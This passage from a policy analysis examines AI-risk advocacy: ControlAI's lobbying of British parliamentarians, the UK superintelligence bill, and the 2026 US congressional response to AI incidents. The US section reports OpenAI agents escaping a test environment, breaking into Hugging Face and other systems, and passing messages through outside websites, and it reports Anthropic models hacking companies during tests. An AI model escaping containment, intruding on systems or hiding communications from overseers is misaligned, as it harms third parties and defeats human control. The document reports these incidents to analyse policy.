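García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work on constituency problems. The nutrition brief worked best on readers without an opinion, and these politicians seem to have had little opinion about AI.

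She therefore avoids terms such as "frontier systems" and explains the ideas behind them instead. She also thinks a good argument must be easy to repeat, since anyone who signs a statement will have to explain why to colleagues and voters. One of her standard lines is that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI model learns from data, and its developers cannot tell why it behaves as it does just by inspecting it.

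García Martínez learned to make a clear request after a parliamentarian interrupted her halfway through an explanation to ask what they were supposed to do about it. She now mentions possible next steps earlier. Making a request also helps her judge how a meeting went. Politicians are usually polite whatever they think, so she learns more from a signature than from praise.

Early supporters were the hardest to win, since nobody wanted to be the first to sign. After about ten had signed, the number of supporters grew steadily with each briefing. At 40 to 50, winning support became easier, as supporters introduced their colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted on the list. ControlAI started without the trusted intermediary that the research recommends and recruited its own. García Martínez noticed little difference between the parties, while a background in computing, or in other problems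 that need international cooperation, mattered more.

These are a practitioner's impressions. They fit research on clarity and trust, but the same facts could have other explanations. Politicians introduced by a supporter are probably more sympathetic than strangers, so the signing rate would rise even if the list of names persuaded nobody. García Martínez also advises keeping about 80 per cent of a pitch constant and experimenting with the rest. If she had chosen the variations at random and recorded who signed, she would now have evidence about which arguments work.

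### How ControlAI compares with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. They disclose this, along with the fact that ControlAI could comment on their draft, and they end by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money.

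Their own figures support a more modest conclusion. Some of the eight, such as a pledge for local councillors and a Greenpeace campaign that counted voters, are hard to compare with ControlAI. The table shows the three closest comparisons, with yearly rates calculated from the numbers in the post.

| Campaign | What supporters did | Parliamentarians a year | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | Signed the statement on superintelligence | 94 | About 35 |
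| Zero Hour, from 2020 | Backed a climate and nature bill | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge, from 2011 | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, from 2005 | Signed a parliamentary motion for a climate law | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour comes entirely from peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Only about 46 of its 125 signatories were MPs, which is 7 per cent of the House of Commons. How many signatories ControlAI gained per year also depends on the starting date. lgonza and the co-author count 16 months from December 2024, but García Martínez dates her first briefings to September, and counting from then lowers the rate to 75 a year.

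The other campaigns had the advantage of issues that politicians already knew. Before ControlAI's campaign started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Signing a parliamentary motion is also easy. The comparison campaigns were all well known and fairly successful, so the typical campaign probably does worse. But novelty can help too, as it did with some early American state laws on AI, and MPs did not have to defy their party on superintelligence, because no British party had a fixed position on it.

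The comparison also covers only recruitment, not policy outcomes. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act within three and a half years, and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum.

### Why the signatures are hard to interpret

The politicians who accepted a meeting were probably receptive, like the mayors who came to the tax session, so a campaign that briefed every MP should expect a lower rate than 48.5 per cent.

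Parliamentarians could also sign the statement without agreeing with the experts, because its first paragraph only reports what experts have said. A Labour MP might sign to hold the government to its promise on regulation, and a former defence minister might sign because of the paragraph on security. García Martínez regards a signature as acknowledging concern about extinction, and for many signatories it surely is. But nobody asked them to estimate the risk before and after the briefing, so there is no way to calculate how much weight they gave to what they heard.

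There was also no comparison group, and some British parliamentarians would have become interested in AI anyway, as American local officials did after ChatGPT's release. García Martínez acknowledges that the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development had an influence. Other campaigners were also active. The MP who opened a debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two members of PauseAI, another campaign group, for help in preparing, and also thanked the author of a book on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

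### A test that would show more

ControlAI has about three people briefing British parliamentarians, so some politicians have to wait. It could decide the order by lottery. Researchers would then compare how many of those briefed early and how many of those still waiting had taken some public action, such as asking a minister about superintelligence or speaking about it in a debate. The official record lists these actions for everyone, so the researchers would not need a survey. They could also classify the speeches without knowing who had been briefed.

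Suppose that 5 per cent of lawmakers would take such a step without a briefing and 15 per cent would after one. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 limit the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent and give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. This works out at 7.84 × 0.175 ÷ 0.01, or about 137, so ControlAI would need about 140 lawmakers in each group.

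That assumes everyone invited attends, but only 38 per cent of the invited Brazilian mayors did. If British lawmakers attended at the same rate, a 10-point effect on those who attended would shrink to 3.8 points across everyone invited, and each group would need about 690 people, when there are only 650 MPs. ControlAI could avoid this by randomly choosing half of the people who had already agreed to meet and briefing them several months later than the rest. But it would need 280 people who had agreed, and García Martínez took about a year and a half to hold 140 introductory briefings.

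A smaller trial could measure signatures instead. ControlAI would email the statement to two groups and brief only one of them before counting signatures. If 10 per cent signed after the email alone and 45 per cent after a meeting, about 22 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The trial would show whether the meetings produce signatures, but not whether signatures have any effect.

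Either version would probably understate the campaign's effect, because briefed politicians talk to colleagues who are still waiting. García Martínez believes that most of the recent growth came from such conversations. Still, a lottery would cost little and would not delay anyone's briefing longer than necessary.

### Opening with extinction

When ControlAI first showed its statement to some MPs and parliamentary staff, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Their advice was sensible, because an MP can stop listening to an unknown campaigner in the first minute if a claim sounds like science fiction. The word also draws the MP's attention to the most disputed part of the evidence, when less extreme dangers, such as cyberattacks, might justify similar laws. Some experts warned GO-Science that talk of extinction may distract from present harms.

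García Martínez's reply is partly about honesty, since leading scientists describe the danger in this way and she does not think it is her place to soften their message. She also explains her technique. If she says that AI could cause extinction, the listener asks her to prove it, and she has no special authority. So she shows the 2023 statement in which researchers and company heads called reducing the risk a global priority, points out signatories such as Hinton, Bengio and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and asks what could be worrying them. If an MP suspects company bosses of exaggerating to attract investors, she answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees risked losing valuable shares to give similar warnings.

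More than 100 parliamentarians have since signed, so the prediction that nobody would was wrong. This doesn't show that extinction is the best opening. About half of the people ControlAI briefed did not sign. A statement about security alone might have persuaded more of them to sign, or it might have attracted fewer supporters willing to act. ControlAI could test this by choosing at random which opening to use in each briefing.

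The list of signatories also leaves out sceptical experts such as LeCun, so an MP sees only one side. An MP who signed because of the names on the list may waver after encountering the sceptics, and an advocate who had already mentioned them would lose less trust.

García Martínez also has a rule that she needs much more negative feedback to change a core message than a minor one. The rule kept her going when a few people gave her discouraging advice early on. It would also make her slow to notice if the message really were failing, because it sets a higher bar for unwelcome evidence than for welcome evidence.

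### From a statement to a bill

Parliamentary activity followed, and ControlAI's part in some of it is clearly documented.

| Date | What happened | ControlAI's part |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Two House of Lords debates, one of them on an international moratorium | Had briefed peers and attended one debate by invitation |
| 18 March 2026 | MPs tabled an amendment on shutting down AI systems in an emergency | Helped to draft it |
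| 8 September 2026 | Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence | Drafted it |
| 11 September 2026 | Over 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister in support of the bill | Published the letter |

Speeches in the Lords went well beyond the wording of the campaign statement. On 8 January, one peer asked ministers to protect humanity from extinction and feared that they had perhaps five years to act (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government had been more guarded the month before, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He pointed to the AI Security Institute's work on the evidence.

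Sobel proposed the March amendment to a government bill on cybersecurity, with 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened essential services, national security or many lives. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment may contain the first legal definition of superintelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government later rejected the idea of a kill switch, and argues that such a power could work only with international agreement.

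The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would go further by banning anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK. It would also let the government monitor and restrict precursors, the resources developers could use to build superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the organisation wrote the bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can get round or disable the human authorities responsible.

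That definition won't go out of date as quickly as a computing threshold, but it is harder to apply, because a developer may not know whether a model could defeat the authorities until somebody has built and tested it. The bill therefore depends heavily on the powers over precursors. A British ban would do little about companies that train their models abroad, so the bill would also commit the government to seeking an international one. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that American lawmakers had proposed a similar bill.

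The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, though Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. The letter to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, followed three days later. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They asked Burnham to back the bill and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. The government repeated that the bill was not the right approach.

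ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers and peers, who have little say over which bills pass. lgonza and the co-author counted 530 meetings that ministers held with the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. They warn that the two kinds of access are not directly comparable, and ControlAI did brief the prime minister's office. Still, a backbencher's bill rarely becomes law unless the government gives it time, and the people who decide whether to do so were mostly hearing from companies.

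### The second reading and afterwards

The Commons had set Friday 13 November for the bill's second reading, when MPs debate the principle of a bill, but that debate almost certainly did not happen. Second readings take place in the main chamber, and Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate there six days later as the first on regulating advanced AI. Sobel had introduced his bill under the ten-minute rule, and such bills normally wait behind others on a Friday. If time runs out, a single MP can stop one by objecting. It is unclear whether an MP objected or Sobel postponed the reading.

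Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to use the debate on 19 November to call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems and for Britain to lead international cooperation through the G20. Backbenchers had secured the debate, so it could not change the law.

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control, telling the public about risks, letting independent experts check developers, and using AI for good. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This met part of the September letter's request, but he did not propose a ban.

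ControlAI's supporters can reasonably claim that they helped bring the subject to Burnham's attention. Burnham himself cited a letter from the AI Security Institute and his talks with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he also mentioned evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. He called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

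## AI agent incidents and the US Congress in 2026

Burnham could do little about the July break-in, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies. The US Congress could regulate them, and some of its members already had draft AI bills. According to the research on timing, prepared proposals have their best chance when a sudden event occurs. By early December far more members were talking about the danger, but Congress had not passed any of the bills.

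### What the public learned

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype, escaped a test environment and entered several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July and said it had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during security tests. It said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

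OpenAI investigated the break-in, as did two outside groups: METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. More details came out for weeks. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that six research groups had found the agents using at least ten other websites to pass messages.

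Most earlier evidence about AI escaping control came from laboratory tests. This incident also happened during a test, but the agents attacked a company that had not agreed to take part. It gave officials who heard about it good reason to think that developers lose control of their agents more easily than they claim. It was weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because people stopped the agents and sceptics could point out that OpenAI had switched the safeguards off.

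### Proposals that were ready in July

On 4 June, six weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that it would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, undergo outside audits twice a year and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day. For three years, it would also have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

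The two sponsors split the draft into separate bills because a single bill would have had to go through up to eight House committees. They introduced the part on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the package had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

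Other members moved just as quickly. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before release on the day of OpenAI's admission, so he must have written it earlier. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. They had probably started work on it before 21 July too, though possibly after Hugging Face's disclosure the week before.

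The oldest proposal was a Senate AI safety bill that John Thune, now the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, first introduced in November 2023. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), they were revising it in September with Ted Cruz, who two years earlier had attacked RAND's part in Biden's order. Semafor reported that Cruz had written that the bill would address catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. He was now working on dangers that RAND's witnesses had raised in 2023, but with a narrower remedy and a Republican leader's support.

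### Warnings from inside Anthropic

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic after four months, posted that AI developers sincerely thought their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ended. He had given up his shares in the company to leave. Several current employees publicly agreed with him. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI.

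Coxon published no new test results. Congress had known about the break-in for seven weeks, and scientists as prominent as Hinton had been giving the same warning since 2023. His post may have had more effect because he had made a personal sacrifice for it, which made it hard to dismiss as advertising. García Martínez uses the same argument when British MPs suspect company bosses of exaggerating.

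One senior Democrat on a House committee, who spoke anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker still wanted a special committee on AI, partly so that other committees' staff would not have to learn the subject. An advocate who counted only public statements would have missed this reaction.

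Those calling for action also disagreed about what to do. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Two days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks on a bill, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the bill would let companies police themselves. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress could not rush AI legislation. President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

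### An hour with Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, wrote to his colleagues on about 9 September, inviting them to a private briefing. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it would be held on the afternoon of 16 September and last an hour. The speakers were Hinton; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution on AI; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the break-in. Stan noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

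Unlike Hinton and Tegmark, who were there mainly to explain what might follow, Cotra could tell senators what had happened and how she knew. Asked how long Congress had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit. He called the break-in a "little Chernobyl". The comparison is vivid but loose, since the Chernobyl disaster killed people and forced whole towns to evacuate.

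Sanders invited both parties, but published accounts of the briefing do not list the senators who came, which makes its effect hard to judge. The Brazilian mayors who attended the session on tax already wanted to raise more revenue, and senators who spend an hour listening to Hinton probably already worry about AI. If few Republicans came, the briefing could hardly have changed the politics of the Republican-controlled Senate.

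Its timing was good for attention, because it took place eight days after Coxon's post, but poor for legislation, because the House was in its last week before a six-week break for the elections.

### The superintelligence ban and the White House accord

On 3 September, before Coxon's warning or the briefing, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. They introduced it on 23 and 24 September. It resembles the British bill that ControlAI drafted, but would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

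*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty". It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. This definition is broader than the usual one, and a lawyer could argue that it already covers some existing models.

The pause would cover more than the ban. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers could not train or modify even a model the size of GPT-4. The department could change the figure every year, but the pause would begin before it had written any rules.

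At the end of September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that the accord left open the possibility of regulation, while Trump encouraged the industry to police itself. The accord gave legislators who wanted to avoid a vote a reason to wait and see whether it worked. It also made it harder for the companies to oppose outside audits in principle, because they had agreed to them.

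### After the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. From January they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Members put forward more proposals, and sponsors revised older ones.

| Proposal | First made public | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|
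| Thune–Klobuchar bill | November 2023 | Under revision with Cruz since September |
| FRONTIER Act | June 2026, as part of a larger draft | Trahan is rewriting it, perhaps without Obernolte |
| Anthropic's draft bill | June 2026, as a policy framework | Shared privately with members of Congress |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | Introduced; Lieu plans to push for it in the new Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 3 September 2026 | In committee; Sanders will revive it in January |
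| Stop Rogue AI Act: standards for tracking and controlling AI agents | 9 September 2026 | Announced by one member of each party |
| SAFE AI Act | 19 November 2026 | Outline only |

The FRONTIER Act began as a compromise between the parties, and the election shifted it towards the Democrats' position. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. He had five co-sponsors when he introduced the bill, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed 11 in mid-November.

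Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, wrote the SAFE AI Act with a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. The bill would require safety plans and incident reports, let the government stop a dangerous model in an emergency, and leave states free to set stricter rules. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name.

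Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only through a federal judge, and only if the government could foresee a disaster in the near future that would cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) pointed out that no disclosed incident has come close to that. On 30 November, Amodei went further in a second essay and proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop the next one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported Casar's reply that Congress should ban AI too powerful to control.

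On 4 December, AP reported that there was still no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Members had not agreed whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether to create a new committee. Some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a special House committee to protect their own powers. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

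### Kingdon's streams, and what disasters usually do

Kingdon's account fits these months well. The break-in and Coxon's warning strengthened the problem stream, and the policy stream already held several proposals. The politics stream was unfavorable, because Trump opposed binding rules and the leaders of both houses were in no hurry to act. The elections changed that only in part. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

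The proposals that moved fastest in July were ones members had already drafted, as Kingdon would predict. But between June and December, the focus of drafting shifted from models that might help terrorists towards agents that act without permission, and the Stop Rogue AI Act's sponsors cited the break-in. An advocate with a finished bill on biological weapons would have had to rewrite part of it.

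Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines focusing events as sudden, harmful events that the public and officials learn about at almost the same moment. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 is a standard example of one that led to a law. Congress had argued over oil spill law for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months after the spill. By that standard, five months without an AI law is too soon to call a failure. But Exxon's oil covered hundreds of miles of coast, while nobody outside the companies concerned could see the damage the agents did.

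Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin measured the effect of focusing events more exactly in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020). They found that a mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in that state over the next year by 15 per cent. Republican-controlled legislatures passed more laws loosening gun restrictions, and the researchers found no significant rise in laws tightening them. Congress in 2026 has likewise produced many bills, but no law. A shock can also lead to looser rules, as it did in those Republican-controlled states, and the next Congress could pass a weak federal law that overrides California's.

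How fast attention fades is harder to judge here. Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that the public typically loses interest in a problem once it realises what solving it would cost. Other news can displace a problem sooner. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied about 5,000 natural disasters and found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with an event like the Olympic Games. Congress was still paying attention to AI in December, but new disclosures, Coxon's warning and an election had each renewed its interest, so nobody can tell how long the July break-in alone would have held members' attention.

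In November more than two dozen representatives from both parties formed a caucus that will assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond, which is useful preparation for the next incident.

The dispute over selling AI chips to China shows what a full policy window looks like. A scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, revived it in November. Members already had several bills on chip exports, and they tried to attach them to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported this. The sponsors of the AI safety bills had drafts and public alarm, but they had no must-pass bill to attach the drafts to and no agreement between the two leaders.

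### Four explanations for the shift

The break-in is the most obvious cause, and sponsors of both the Stop Rogue AI Act and the SAFE AI Act cited incidents like it. But members who already wanted regulation had good reason to cite it, which would be symbolic use. Sanders had held a panel with Tegmark in the spring and complained that the Senate was having "no serious discussion" of the danger, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. The break-in gave him an audience for a view he already held. Interest from members who take up the subject for other reasons is better evidence of influence. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, demanded details from OpenAI and called its conduct "reckless", as IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported. But he had also criticised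 technology companies for years.

Coxon's warning explains the timing of the September alarm better than the break-in does, because dozens of members spoke up within three days of the warning. It cannot explain the July bills, which came before it. The two causes also reinforced each other, because a warning about uncontrollable AI sounds less like science fiction after an AI has escaped from a test.

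Voters' views are a third explanation. In an exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't separate anger about electricity bills from fear of extinction. Crowell & Moring counted more than 40 voter-approved local measures restricting data centres. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives about 33 and attributes them mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

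Congress's agenda supports this explanation. In September Johnson scheduled a vote on a narrow data-centre bill and showed no sign of wanting broader AI rules. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that would also protect households from the energy costs of data centres. No bill on catastrophic risk had got that far. Voters also complained about jobs, and in July Warner proposed a fund for retraining workers. If votes in Congress follow voters' most immediate complaints, AI safety may advance only where someone can tie it to one of those complaints.

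Voters do worry about the technology itself. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. But that opinion, like the local officials' support for safe and fair AI, is too broad to help a senator decide which bill to support.

The final explanation is party politics. Democrats campaigned on Republican inaction, and their victory changed these bills' prospects more than anything that happened in July. Yet five of the seven proposals in the table had a Republican sponsor, and Moran, who wanted shutdown powers, also warned that "we need AI to flourish". This fits what Jacobson and colleagues found among state legislators, who agreed about the problem but disagreed about the remedy.

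Wiblin, who hosts a podcast that encourages people to work on AI risk, gives most of the credit to the break-in and Coxon's resignation. He thinks AI was only the fourth or fifth most important reason for the Republicans' defeat. As an advocate, he has more interest in making the first claim than the second. The record suggests that the break-in provided the example, insiders led more members to speak about catastrophe, and the election determined who will control the agenda in January. But these events overlapped, and there is only one Congress, so nobody can measure their separate effects.

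### What prepared briefings gained

Obernolte and Trahan could introduce a bill two days after OpenAI's admission because they had spent months on it. Wiblin concludes that advocates should write good legislation now, since a more serious incident could make Congress far more willing to act, with less time to think and more of the legislators involved knowing little about AI. That is plausible, but a law written for a danger nobody has seen may not fit the real one well.

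The case that the briefing influenced Congress is weaker. Sanders and Casar announced their ban nearly two weeks earlier, so the briefing cannot have prompted the bill. Hinton and the others may have won the bill co-sponsors or encouraged other senators to write their own, but many of those senators had also read Coxon's post and the newspapers.

Tegmark warned of the same danger at both of Sanders's events, which allows a rough comparison. There was little visible activity in the Senate after the spring panel, but a surge after the September briefing. The message had changed less than the circumstances, which suggests that the break-in made senators more willing to listen. But the September speakers also included Hinton and an investigator with first-hand knowledge, and the surge had started before they spoke.

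Advocates can prepare for a fairer test. If the new caucus offers briefings after the next incident and more members apply than it can see at once, it could draw lots to decide whom to brief first, as ControlAI could in London. Groups that draft legislation could also keep dated copies and publish them afterwards, so that anyone can compare their wording with the bills that follow.
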